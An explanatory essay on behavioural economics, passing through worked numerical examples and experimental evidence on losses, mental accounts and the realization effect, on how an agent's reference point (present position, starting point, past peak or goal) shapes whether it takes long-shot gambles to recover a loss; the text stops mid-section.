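# Reference points and the appetite for long shots: how what an agent compares itself with decides whether it gambles after a loss

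## Reference points, losses and gambles to recover

A reference point is the outcome that an agent counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Outcomes above it are gains, and outcomes below it make up the loss domain. The agent can be a person, a fund manager, a firm or a computer program that learns from rewards, as long as it judges outcomes by their distance from the reference point and not only by their size. *Reference Point Effects* (Dean, 2022), a set of lecture slides on behavioral economics, asks students how they feel about their stipend and whether their answer would change if they had expected $90,000, or $10,000, as most people's would.

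An agent that has fallen below its reference point may accept a bet it would normally refuse, even one that loses money on average, when only a win would undo the loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. How much risk the agent takes, and for how long, depends on where its reference point lies and whether that point moves down after the loss.

### The shape of gains and losses

Suppose an agent can either take 50 for certain or toss a fair coin for 100 or nothing. The two options are equal on average, and a cautious agent takes the 50. Now suppose the agent must either lose 50 for certain or toss the coin and lose 100 or nothing. The same agent may well prefer to toss.

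Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, trace this reversal to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change matters less the farther it lies from the reference point. The first 50 gained is worth more than the second 50, so it makes little sense to stake the first on an even chance of the second. The first 50 lost also hurts more than the second, so the agent will risk losing another 50 for an even chance of avoiding the first loss.

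A well-known experiment, which Dean retells, shows that a change of wording can move people from one attitude to the other. Subjects chose between two programs against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. The wording had shifted the reference point. The first group compared the outcomes with 600 deaths, so saving 200 people was a gain, while the second compared them with nobody dying, so 400 deaths were a loss.

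These choices fit prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and which, according to Barberis (2012), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, many regard as the best available description of how people evaluate risk in experiments. At its center is a value function, a curve that assigns a number to each gain or loss. The curve flattens as gains grow, flattens again as losses grow, and is steeper on the side of losses. One simple curve with these properties is:

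- value of a gain of size x = 1 − exp(−x/100)
- value of a loss of size x = −2.25 × (1 − exp(−x/100))

Here exp(−x/100) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x/100. It equals 1 when x is zero and shrinks toward zero as x grows. To judge a gamble, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In prospect theory, people also distort the probabilities, above all by giving small ones too much weight, but the calculations here use the true probabilities.

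The formula reproduces the opening choice. A certain gain of 50 has a value of 0.39, and an even chance of gaining 100 has a value of 0.32, so the agent takes the 50. A certain loss of 50 has a value of −0.89, and an even chance of losing 100 has a value of −0.71, so the agent takes the gamble. The first 50 lost lowers value by 0.89, and the next 50 by only 0.54. A convex loss region is a range of losses in which each further unit lost lowers value by less than the one before. Within it, the agent prefers a gamble to a certain loss equal to the gamble's average. On this curve, the whole loss domain is such a region. No loss, however large, has a value below −2.25, so an agent already deep in the loss domain can lose a good deal more money with little further drop in value.

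The factor of 2.25 is a conventional figure for loss aversion, which means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Köbberling and Wakker (2005), in *An Index of Loss Aversion*, separate it from the other sources of people's attitudes to risk by measuring it at the reference point. They divide the slope of the curve just below that point by the slope just above. Here the slopes are 0.0225 and 0.01, which gives 2.25. The measure works only if the slopes are finite. Another popular curve, which raises the gain or loss to a power such as 0.88, becomes infinitely steep at the reference point, so the ratio of its slopes there has no definite value.

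Loss aversion and the convex loss region have opposite effects on gambling, though they are easily confused. Loss aversion makes an agent at its reference point cautious. Facing an even chance of losing 50, the agent in the formula needs a possible win of about 217 before it will play. But loss aversion doesn't affect the choice between two losses, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both sides and cancels out. The agent gambles in that choice because the loss curve is convex. If the curve were a straight line, 2.25 times as steep as the line for gains, the agent would be indifferent between a certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing.

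The evidence for loss aversion is good but less uniform than textbook accounts suggest. In one study Dean describes, only 45% of subjects would play a gamble with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. Dean notes that this alone proves little about reference points, since a very strong general dislike of risk could produce the same refusals. A better test changes the reference point but keeps the final amounts the same. Experimenters gave one group 3,500 agoras (35 Israeli shekels), then offered them either 500 more for certain or an even chance of winning 1,500 or losing 500. They gave a second group nothing in advance and offered them either 4,000 for certain or an even chance of 5,000 or 3,000. Both groups faced the same final sums with the same probabilities, yet 38% of the first group took the risk, against 54% of the second, presumably because only people who already had 3,500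 could see 3,000 as a loss. However, Dean also cites work by Chapman and colleagues, who found that about half of people in a representative US sample were tolerant of losses, and who suspect that earlier research relied too heavily on students. The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 is therefore better treated as a convenient setting than as a constant of human nature.

A long shot is a gamble with a small chance of a large win and a large chance of a loss. An agent gambles for resurrection when it takes a gamble, often an unfavorable one, because only a win would undo an earlier loss. Someone who buys a lottery ticket with spare change takes a long shot but has nothing to win back. Tossing a coin for 40 to recover a loss of 40 is gambling for resurrection, but at even odds. When the loss is large compared with what the agent has left to stake, gambling for resurrection requires a long shot,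 because a small stake can recover a large loss only at long odds.

### Where the reference point comes from

None of this helps to predict what an agent will do unless we know its reference point, and the founders of the subject admitted that they had no rule for finding it. The economist Harry Markowitz had the basic idea in his 1952 paper "The Utility of Wealth". According to a talk abstract from the Oxford Mathematical Institute, he explained why people both seek and avoid risk by making utility depend on the deviation from customary wealth instead of on wealth itself. Customary wealth is a reference point, and it usually equals present wealth. Markowitz wished for a formula to cover the exceptions. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) quotes his admission: "But I do not have such a rule and formula."

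Kahneman and Tversky had strong grounds for using gains and losses in place of total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observe that someone offered a $20 bet on a coin toss normally thinks about winning or losing $20, not about two states of total wealth that differ by $40. In that case the reference point is obviously what the person has now. Their 1979 theory contained no rule for other cases, and they still gave no general rule when they returned to the question in 1991. They said that the reference point usually corresponds to the current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with other people can also influence it.

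Markowitz, like Kahneman and Tversky, took the present position as the normal reference point. An agent that compares itself with its present position has no loss to win back before it bets. To gamble for resurrection, an agent must compare itself with an earlier position, or with one it never held.

Baillon and colleagues object that this vagueness lets theorists choose the reference point after seeing what people did. Almost any choice will then fit, and no experiment can properly test the theory. The reference point can even come from the options themselves. In one of their examples, a person chooses between an even chance of 100 or nothing and a gamble that pays 75 with probability one quarter and 25 otherwise. A cautious person may start from 25, the most they can secure, and see 75 as a gain, while a bolder person may start from 75, the smaller of the two top prizes, and see 25 as a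 loss.

Theorists disagree about how the reference point is set. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin derive it from the agent's rational expectations. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, instead makes it the solution to the agent's own maximization problem. Dean suspects that "reference dependence" covers several phenomena with different causes, in which case there may be no single rule.

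### An agent that has fallen from 130 to 60

The example used throughout this section is an agent that began with 100, rose to 130 and has since fallen to 60. It cannot fall below 0, so the most it can still lose is 60. At some point it set itself a goal of 150.

The reference point could be any number in that history, or it could be what the agent had expected, which the history doesn't show. A fair coin toss for 40 would leave the agent with either 100 or 20. To show how the choice of reference point matters, the table applies the value function above to this toss for each candidate.

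| Reference point | Level | Where the agent stands at 60 | Value of standing still | Value of the toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present position | 60 | At the reference point | 0 | −0.21 | Refuses |
| Starting point | 100 | 40 below | −0.74 | −0.62 | Tosses |
| Past peak | 130 | 70 below | −1.13 | −1.04 | Tosses |
| Goal | 150 | 90 below | −1.34 | −1.26 | Tosses |
| Expectation | A single figure, or a whole range of outcomes with their probabilities | Depends on what it believed | – | – | – |

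The money, the coin and the curve are the same in every row, so the difference in reference point determines whether the agent plays. An agent that kept its goal of 150 could also take a much worse bet than the fair toss, staking all 60 it has on a one-in-ten chance of reaching 150. That bet pays back 15 on average. Whether the agent would accept such poor odds depends on how far it is below the reference point.

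So far the reference point has stood still. A second question is how fast it moves once the agent's position has changed, and it is worth keeping apart from the question of which quantity serves as the reference point in the first place. Suppose the agent had grown used to 130 by the time it stood there, and that after the fall to 60 its reference point drifts down toward its new position. The adaptation rate is the share of the remaining distance that the reference point closes in one period:

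new reference point = old reference point + adaptation rate × (present position − old reference point)

At a rate of one half, the reference point moves from 130 to 95, then to about 78 and about 69 over three periods. The agent then sees itself as only 9 below its reference point, so it has little left to win back. At a rate of one tenth, it is still 51 below after three periods. The reference point reaches the present position in one period if the rate is 1, and stays at 130 if the rate is 0.

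A moving reference point can also make the agent's choices inconsistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Baillon and colleagues point out that reference dependence by itself does not violate the theory as long as the reference point stays fixed. An agent with a fixed reference point and undistorted probabilities still maximizes the average of a utility function, though one with an unusual shape. Once the reference point moves, the same 60 can be a painful loss in one period and close to neutral a few periods later, and the agent can turn down a gamble it would have taken the day before, although neither its money nor the odds have changed.

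The two questions are partly linked, because choosing some quantities as the reference point also determines how fast it moves. The present position moves whenever the agent's fortune does. A goal of 150 stays there until the agent revises it or gives it up. While a past peak serves as the reference point, it can only rise.

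## How the distance below the reference point sets the odds

So far the agent at 60 has been offered only a coin toss for 40. Suppose it can now take any fair gamble, meaning one that leaves its average wealth at 60, as long as no outcome takes it below 0. It could toss a coin for 10, or stake everything on a one-in-a-hundred chance of 6,000. With the value function used so far and a reference point between 60 and about 192, the best gamble is to stake all 60 on landing exactly on the reference point.

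### Finding the best fair gamble

With a reference point of 130, the curve of value against wealth rises from −1.64 at a wealth of 0 to −1.13 at 60 and 0 at 130, getting steeper all the way. Above 130 it flattens. A fair gamble at a wealth of 60 has one outcome below 60 and one above. The gamble's value is the height at 60 of the straight line joining those two points on the curve, because the outcomes' distances from 60 determine both the probabilities and the line's height there. The best fair gamble is the one whose line is highest at 60.

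Mathematicians find that line with a concave envelope. A curve is concave if no straight line between two of its points rises above it, and *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) defines the envelope of a function as the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below it. It has the shape of a string stretched tight over the top of the curve. Here the envelope runs straight from the floor at 0 to the reference point at 130, then follows the curve. Its height at 60 is −0.88, which is what staking everything on reaching 130 is worth to the agent. Not gambling is worth −1.13, and the coin toss is worth −1.04.

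More complicated gambles can't improve on this, because every outcome has a value on or below the string. The string is concave, so averaging those points never produces a point above it.

If a fair bet leaves the agent with either its reference point r or nothing, its average final wealth must equal its present wealth w, so it wins with probability w/r. When w is 60 and r is 130, that probability is 0.46.

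The string meets the curve at the reference point because the curve has a kink there. Between 0 and 130, the string rises by 0.0126 per unit of wealth. The first unit of gain beyond 130 raises the curve by only 0.01, and later units raise it by less, so an agent that aimed higher would lose more from the smaller chance of winning than it would gain from the larger prize.

Finance researchers have long used this construction. *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of lecture slides, presents Jennifer Carpenter's 2000 model, in which a fund manager receives a fixed sum plus a share of whatever the fund earns above a benchmark, and the fund can't fall below zero. The manager dislikes risk, but the contract pays the same whether the fund ends just short of the benchmark or with nothing. The string therefore runs from zero to a point somewhat above the benchmark, and under the best strategy the fund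 never finishes between those two values. As the fund falls toward zero, the manager's risky holdings grow without limit relative to what is left.

The result also holds when the benchmark moves. In *Deep Learning Methods for S Shaped Utility Maximisation* (2024), the benchmark can fluctuate at random, and the investor's best strategy still steers wealth either to zero or to the region where the curve is concave. *Portfolio selection with exogenous and endogenous transaction costs* (2025) gives a worked example with ordinary investments. Below the point where string and curve meet, the investor puts everything into the risky asset, provided its expected return is higher than the safe rate.

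### The worst odds the agent accepts

An agent that gains from a fair gamble will also accept one that is somewhat unfair. How unfair can it be? Take a break-even gamble, one whose winning outcome brings the agent exactly back to its reference point, and suppose that losing leaves it with nothing. Winning has a value of zero, so only two quantities matter:

- value of standing still = −2.25 × (1 − exp(−(r − w)/100))
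- value of the gamble = −2.25 × (1 − exp(−r/100)) × (chance of losing)

Setting them equal and solving for the chance of winning gives

worst chance accepted = 1 − (1 − exp(−(r − w)/100)) / (1 − exp(−r/100))

The table applies this to an agent with wealth of 60. The last column gives the expected wealth sacrificed, which is 60 minus the agent's average wealth after taking the gamble at the worst odds it would accept.

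| Reference point | Distance below it | Fair chance | Worst chance accepted | Expected wealth sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | – | Takes no gamble | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 12.2 |
| 130 | 70 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 20.0 |
| 150 | 90 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 24.6 |

A more distant reference point lengthens the fair odds, because the same stake has to win more. It also widens the gap between the fair odds and the worst odds the agent accepts. The agent with a goal of 150 will accept an expected loss of up to 41% of its wealth for a chance to reach it.

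Even that agent would turn down the one-in-ten chance of reaching 150 described earlier, because it requires a chance of 0.24. An agent with 60 would need a reference point of about 222 to accept a one-in-ten chance of reaching it. Long shots become acceptable sooner when the agent has little left. With a reference point of 130 and only 10 to stake, the fair chance is 0.077, and the agent accepts a chance of 0.039.

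Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, use this kind of threshold as their general measure of an agent's attitude to risk. The threshold is the winning probability at which the agent would be indifferent between the gamble and staying put, whereas older measures use the amount of money the agent would give up to avoid the gamble. For any two-outcome gamble, the threshold equals the value the agent would lose if the gamble failed, divided by the difference in value between winning and losing, which includes the formula above as a special case.

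Their measure also shows why the agent accepts such poor odds. With a reference point of 130, the agent risks 60 to gain 70, but in terms of value it risks only 0.50 to gain 1.13, because the curve is nearly flat near the floor and steep near the reference point. Vaidanis and Kountouris prove that, over a range of outcomes, the threshold lies below the fair chance for every gamble exactly when the value function is strictly convex there, and above it for every gamble exactly when the function is strictly concave. The new measure and the older utility-based one give the same answer on whether an agent likes a given gamble, but they can differ on whether its dislike grows with the stakes.

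### What loss aversion does and doesn't do

The loss-aversion coefficient cancels here, as it did in the choice between two losses. An agent with a coefficient of 1 accepts a break-even gamble at the same odds as an agent with a coefficient of 5, so a designer could not discourage these gambles by raising the coefficient.

Loss aversion does affect where the agent stops. The string meets the curve at the reference point only if the loss-aversion coefficient is at least (r/100) / (1 − exp(−r/100)). This minimum is 1.33 for a reference point of 60, 1.58 for 100, 1.79 for 130 and 1.93 for 150. With a lower coefficient, the agent aims above the reference point. At a reference point of 130 and a coefficient of 1, its best fair gamble aims for about 177, with a 34% chance of getting there. Even the agent whose reference point is its present 60 would stake everything on reaching about 83 if its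 coefficient were 1.

The usual estimate of 2.25 is above all four thresholds, but it came from a single study of 25 graduate students, as Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) points out. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. That mean is just above the threshold for a reference point of 150. At the lower end of the interval, the agent would aim for about 156 rather than 150. These corrections are small and don't change the acceptance table.

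### How much depends on the curve

If the loss curve were straight, the string would lie on it from 0 to the reference point. The agent would refuse any unfair break-even gamble, and every sacrifice in the last column of the table would be zero. How much wealth the agent will give up therefore depends on how strongly the loss curve bends.

The evidence supports convexity on average. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 subjects in 69 countries, and found a mean curvature of 0.29 for losses, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.32. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.71 in the power function, which raises the size of the loss to a fixed exponent. An exponent of 1 would give a straight line, and Tversky and Kahneman's widely used estimate was 0.88.

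Loss aversion also cancels out for the power function. The worst chance the agent accepts becomes 1 − ((r − w)/r)^α, where α is the function's exponent. For the agent with 60, the alternatives compare as follows.

| Reference point | Linear losses (fair chance) | Power, exponent 0.88 | Power, exponent 0.71 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 130 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
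| 150 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Every convex curve gives the same ordering, but the sizes differ a lot. At a reference point of 150, the agent sacrifices 24.6 under the exponential curve, 14.4 under the power curve with the average exponent, and 5.7 under the power curve with an exponent of 0.88. The exponential figures also depend on the 100 in the formula, which sets how quickly the loss curve flattens. If it were 1,000, the curve would be almost straight over this range, and the agent with a reference point of 130 would refuse any gamble with a chance of winning below 0.445, compared with a fair chance of 0.46.

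There is no single right curve. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (2025), the later version of the paper, describes the variation between studies as vast and hard to explain. The best predictor of an estimate was how the experimenters had measured it. For instance, subjects' answers implied less curvature when they chose from lists of options than when they made a series of choices between two options. The direction of the effect therefore seems much more certain than its size.

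The power function has an infinite slope at the reference point, so the first tiny gain is worth far more per unit than any later gain, and the string can't touch the curve at the kink. *Optimal consumption with loss aversion and reference to past spending maximum* (2021) shows, for consumption measured against a share of its past maximum, that the point of contact lies strictly above the reference level. With a reference point of 130 and a coefficient of 2.25, the gap is about 2 for an exponent of 0.71 and only about 0.05 for 0.88. This hardly matters to an agent far below its reference point, but an agent exactly at the reference point will also gamble, accepting a small risk of ruin for a very likely small gain. The table's first row, in which the agent takes no gamble, therefore doesn't hold under this function.

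The value curve is steep just below the reference point, so an agent that narrowly misses it will give up a lot on average to reach it. With an exponent of 0.71, an agent that has 99 and a reference point of 100 will accept a gamble with a 96.2% chance of reaching 100 and a 3.8% chance of losing everything. This gamble lowers the agent's expected total by 2.8, although the agent was only 1 short. Under the exponential curve, the same agent would give up at most about 0.6 on average.

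An agent that distorts probabilities would accept even longer odds. Vaidanis and Kountouris show that the threshold then applies to the weight the agent gives to winning, so the real probability has to be calculated from that weight. Imai and colleagues confirm that people, on average, respond too little to differences in probability. Applying their average weighting to the exponential curve lowers the smallest chance of winning the agent accepts from 0.31 to roughly 0.23 for a reference point of 130, and from 0.24 to roughly 0.15 for 150. The adjusted figures are rough because the average weighting comes mostly from studies that assumed other curves.

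### If only small bets are on offer

An agent may not find anyone willing to sell it a single bet that could more than double its money, but it can get the same odds if small fair bets are available. Suppose it starts with 60 and bets 10 at a time on fair coin tosses until it has either 0 or 130. Its chance of reaching 130 is 0.46, the same as with one large fair bet, though it needs 42 tosses on average to finish.

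Xu and Zhou (2011), in *Optimal stopping under probability distortion*, study an agent that watches a fluctuating price and decides when to sell. If the price is not expected to rise or fall on average, the agent can choose a selling rule that produces any distribution of positive sale prices whose average is no higher than the current price. If the agent also does not distort probabilities, its best plan needs only two thresholds, one for taking profits and one for cutting losses, whatever the shape of its utility function, and an agent with a concave utility function sells at once. The price in their model never reaches zero, so an agent whose best lower threshold is zero has no stop-loss and may hold the asset forever.

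However, if the agent can make only one small bet and both outcomes leave it in the loss domain, its distance below the reference point does not affect the odds it requires under the exponential curve, because the curve has the same proportional bend throughout that domain. For a bet of 10, the agent accepts a winning chance of 0.475 or better whether it is 40 or 90 below its reference point. Vaidanis and Kountouris prove that exponential functions have this property in general.

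Repeated bets can leave the agent facing long odds again, even if each bet is only slightly unfair. If the agent keeps betting 10 at a winning chance of 0.475 until it has 130 or 0, its probability of reaching 130 is 0.31, the same as the lowest chance it would accept in a single bet.

Bet size matters when the odds are unfair. Red on a European roulette wheel wins with probability 18/37, or about 0.486. If the agent bet 10 at a time, it would have a 38% chance of reaching 130 from 60, so it plays. If it bet 1 at a time, it would need so many spins that the house edge would cut its chance to about 2%, so it refuses to play. A limit on stakes can therefore stop this kind of gambling, but only if the bets are unfair and the limit is low.

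### If there is no floor

The results so far depend heavily on the floor at 0. If the floor is raised to 40, the agent can lose only 20, and a break-even gamble to 130 has a fair chance of 0.22. The agent accepts a chance of 0.15. These odds are longer than before, but the expected sacrifice falls from 20 to about 6.

If there is no floor and the agent can go into unlimited debt, the reference point no longer sets the odds. A fair gamble can then give the agent a 99% chance of reaching 130 and a 1% chance of ending 6,870 in debt. Since no loss has a value below −2.25, this gamble is worth about −0.02, far better than −1.13 for standing still. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a debt ten times larger is better still. The agent can also aim well above 130 with almost no further loss of value, so for any gamble there is a better one. Even an agent already at its reference point will gamble despite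 its loss aversion, because the disaster's value is bounded and the agent can make its probability as small as it likes. These gambles are the reverse of long shots, with a very likely win and a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

Jin and Zhou (2007), in *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time*, found the same breakdown in a model of investment. If the value of gains has no upper limit and the investor doesn't distort the probabilities of losses, in common market models the investor can make the value of its portfolio as high as it likes by borrowing heavily and betting on a good market. The argument fails once wealth has a lower bound. Giving extra weight to small chances of loss can also prevent the breakdown, because the strategy carries a small chance of disaster.

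This matters for risk control because traders often lose other people's money. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, note that a trader who can at worst lose a job and a reputation may rationally ignore the size of the bank's losses. They show that in many standard market models, a limit on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, has no effect on the utility such a trader can reach. The trader meets the limit by concentrating the losses in the worst states of the market, where selling protection brings in the most money for each unit of probability, and making the disaster ever rarer and larger. A limit based on a concave utility function, which penalizes huge losses more than proportionally, does restrain the trader.

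*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, a 2020 follow-up, offers a simpler remedy. It still measures risk by expected shortfall, but it applies the limit continuously throughout the trading period, whereas Armstrong and Brigo had applied it only once, at the start. A continuous limit does curb the trader's risk-taking.

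## The present position as reference point, and what closes an account

Economists often call the present position the status quo, but the term is ambiguous. Someone who paid 100 for shares now worth 60 could count either figure as the status quo. The current status quo is the agent's position now. A lagged status quo is its position at an earlier moment, such as the price it paid for a share or its balance at the start of the day. The current status quo has an adaptation rate of 1, while a lagged one has a rate of 0 until some event moves the reference point to the present position in a single step.

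Suppose the agent at 60 can risk 40 on a fair coin toss. If its reference point is 60, it plays only if it can win at least 135. If it still compares itself with the 100 it started from, it will play for a win of 29, even though that bet loses more than 5 on average.

Now suppose the agent loses another 40 and has 20 left. If its reference point moves to 20, it still refuses every fair bet. If its reference point stays at 100, it has to multiply its money by five to break even. A fair bet would give it a 0.20 chance of doing so, but it now accepts a long shot with only a 0.13 chance.

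### Open and closed accounts

The usual explanation is that a lagged reference point catches up when a person closes a mental account, an idea that the economist Richard Thaler developed in the 1980s. A mental account is a set of outcomes that a person adds up and judges together, such as an evening's bets at a casino or the gains and losses on one share between purchase and sale. While the account is open, the person compares its balance with the balance at the start. Once they close it, their current position becomes the new reference point.

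Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, turn this into a simple model. Value changes linearly with gains and losses, but the slope for losses is steeper by a factor equal to the loss-aversion coefficient. If the account shows a loss, a win counts at the steeper rate until it has offset the loss, and at the ordinary rate after that. Closing the account resets the balance to zero.

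A bet on the roll of a die wins six times the stake with probability 1/6 and otherwise loses the stake, so it makes money on average. But with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, a person with a closed account values a stake of 1 at 1/6 × 6 − 5/6 × 2.25, or −0.875, and declines. If the account is open and 6 in the red, the win counts 2.25 times as much, so the bet is worth +0.375 and the person accepts. If the account is only 2 in the red, the best stake is one third, which wins exactly 2. Any larger stake would add winnings beyond the break-even point, where they count for less.

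This model produces break-even gambles without a convex loss region, but only when the odds are favorable. It would still need one to explain why people accept unfavorable bets.

### The realization effect

Some studies had found that people take more risk after a loss, and others that they take less. *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) reconciled these findings by distinguishing open accounts from closed ones. Imas argued that the difference depends on whether the loss is still on paper, with the position open, or has been realized by settling up. He defined a loss as realized when money or something else of value moves from one account to another.

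In the first of Imas's experiments, 81 people could bet up to $2 on a die roll in each of four rounds. After the third round, people in one group who had lost money handed their losses to the experimenter in cash, while people in the other group only learned their balance. Among the roughly 50 participants who had lost all three rounds, those with paper losses raised their final bets by an average of $0.23, while those who had paid cut theirs by $0.15. The difference of $0.38 is nearly a fifth of the maximum bet.

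Merkle and colleagues repeated this experiment with 203 students in Mannheim. Each student received €8 in an envelope, and those who had to settle handed back their losses from it. Among the 115 who lost three times in a row, the realization effect was €0.16, or 42% of the original effect, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.34. Pooling the two experiments gives a clearly significant effect of 0.24.

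The replication found less support for loss chasing than for caution after settlement. Students who had settled cut their bets by €0.12, close to Imas's figure, but those with paper losses raised theirs by only €0.04. Merkle and colleagues suggest that the long shot let people break even without betting more. Their averages support this: students with paper losses had lost about €2.67 over three rounds and could have won that back with a final bet of €0.45, less than the €0.78 they were already betting.

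People who had settled bet €0.22 less in the last round than in the first. If closing an account only reset the comparison, the two bets should have been the same. Merkle and colleagues note that the drop would fit a theory in which a loss makes people more sensitive to the next one. However, students with paper losses also lowered their bets, by €0.16, so settlement can explain only a small part of the decline.

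The replication also found a realization effect after gains. Among 71 students who were ahead after three rounds, those with paper gains raised their bets by €0.13, while those who had collected their winnings cut theirs by €0.09, a significant difference. Imas had not analyzed gains, but his data show the same pattern among 24 people, with a difference of $0.55.

Loss aversion, which matters most at the reference point, explains why people take more risk with a paper gain even though the curve for gains makes an agent cautious. In the running example, suppose the agent has risen from 100 to 130. If its account is still open, it will risk 30 on a fair coin for a possible win of 43, because losing would only take it back to 100. If it has closed the account at 130, it needs a possible win of 88 for the same bet. The students' bets fit this explanation. Of 12 people with paper gains of less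 than €2, 11 bet no more than they had gained.

### Why the effect might need long shots

Merkle and colleagues then ran the experiment with two other bets. One had an even chance of winning, and the other usually won a small amount. All three bets returned about €1.17 per euro on average. The long shot is positively skewed, because its rare outcome is a large gain, and the bet with frequent small wins is negatively skewed. The table shows how the last bet changed, in euros.

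| Bet | Chance of winning | Payout per euro | After a paper loss | After a realized loss | Realization effect, losses | Realization effect, gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1/6 | 7.00 | +0.04 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Even chance | 1/2 | 2.33 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Frequent small win | 5/6 | 1.40 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Merkle and colleagues conclude that the effect requires positive skewness, but they have too little data to establish this for losses. Only 37 people with losses faced the even bet, and 70 faced the bet with frequent small wins. The reported test statistics imply 95% intervals of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the even bet and −0.2 to 0.3 for the other. Both intervals include the pooled effect of 0.24 found with long shots.

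*Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019) provides better support. In this large experiment, people could choose their own lotteries and tended to choose negatively skewed ones. Whether outcomes had been settled made little difference to them. They took less risk after losses and more after gains, the opposite of loss chasing.

Long shots can be expected to matter because a €2 stake can win €12 on the long shot, but only €2.66 on the even bet and €0.80 on the bet with frequent small wins. A person who is €4 down can therefore break even only with the long shot. Merkle and colleagues checked whether being able to break even mattered among the 22 people with paper losses on the even bet. Those who could still break even raised their last bet by an average of €0.11, and those who could not break even lowered theirs by an average of €0.38. The groups were too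 small for the difference to be significant.

If that pattern is real, a convex loss region can't fully explain it. The agent with the exponential curve accepts slightly unfair even bets anywhere in the loss domain, whether or not winning would bring it back to its reference point. People who gamble only when they can break even must attach special value to breaking even.

A further reason is that some bets appeal to people even after they have settled. In the model of Merkle and colleagues, a person with a closed account takes the bet with frequent small wins if their loss-aversion coefficient is below 2, but takes the long shot only if it is below 1.2. Many people would therefore take the frequent-win bet whether their account was open or closed. In the third round, those with losses were already staking about €1.70 of a possible €2 on it, compared with about €0.80 on the long shot. The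 threshold for the even bet is 1.33, close to that for the long shot, so this argument does little to explain the weak result for the even bet.

People can also combine even bets into a long shot if they have enough rounds. Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024), in *A Clean Slate*, cite work by Heimer and colleagues showing that loss chasing with fair bets emerges only when people face at least 27 rounds. An experiment with four rounds may be too short to produce it.

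### What counts as closing an account

It is unclear whether a transfer must involve physical money to close an account. Imas ran his second experiment online, telling participants that their losses would move from one account to another, and the effect appeared again. Merkle and colleagues replicated it online by having people type the word "closed" to start the transfer, but the result became unstable when they modestly changed how the instructions related the last round to the earlier ones. Their earlier poster, *Closing a Mental Account* (2018), states that the effect appears reliably only when money physically changes hands. Zhang and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Stivers and colleagues used lottery tickets instead of investments and people chased their losses whether or not they had settled them.

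The trouble may be that a transfer doesn't decide which outcomes a person groups together. Evers, Imas and Kang (2021), in *On the Role of Similarity in Mental Accounting and Hedonic Editing*, propose that people automatically put outcomes that share conspicuous features into the same account. Six studies of how people prefer to time their gains and losses support the idea. If it is right, a fourth roll of the same die could easily join the first three, even after someone has typed "closed", which makes a less clear break than handing over coins.

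Leaving a casino should make an even clearer break. *The effect of paper versus realized losses on subsequent risk-taking* (Meier, Flepp and colleagues, 2020) tested this with individual customers' slot-machine records from a real casino. It treated losses during a visit as paper losses, because the customer could still win the money back, and losses at the end of a visit as realized. During a visit, customers took more risk after losing, especially after large losses. From one visit to the next, small losses made no difference and large ones led customers to take less risk. The published version, *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (Flepp, Meier and Franck, 2021), extends the analysis to gains. The dividing line between small and large losses was about $188.

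These records show that the pattern exists outside the laboratory, with people's own money and at unfavorable odds. They are weaker evidence of its cause. A customer who goes home after a large loss has closed an account, but has also slept, perhaps talked to a spouse, and has less money. Some customers don't come back, so the records can't show how they would have bet.

*Between-session chasing of losses and wins in an online eCasino* (Zhang, Rights and colleagues, 2024) has the same difficulty. It covers 1.9 million sessions by 15,544 gamblers in British Columbia. If gamblers kept their mental accounts open overnight, they should return sooner after a bad session. For each standard deviation by which a loss exceeded their personal average, slot machine players took about 9% longer to return, while roulette players returned about 5% sooner. Most gamblers therefore don't seem to rush back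 to recover a loss, but a longer absence could equally mean that they had closed the account or that they had less money to gamble with.

The averages also obscure the behavior of people with gambling problems, for whom the question matters most. The American Psychiatric Association's criteria for gambling disorder include often returning another day to get even. People who do this have paid their losses and gone home, but they still compare themselves with where they stood before the loss. Settlement evidently did not close the account for many of the people in a survey that Zhang, Imas and Clark cite, in which 76% of those with a diagnosable gambling disorder said they chased their losses, as did 51% of those at risk.

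### Why an agent avoids closing a losing account

An agent that has accepted 60 as its reference point no longer needs to gamble to get back to 100. It could get this relief at any time by selling, so why does it hold on?

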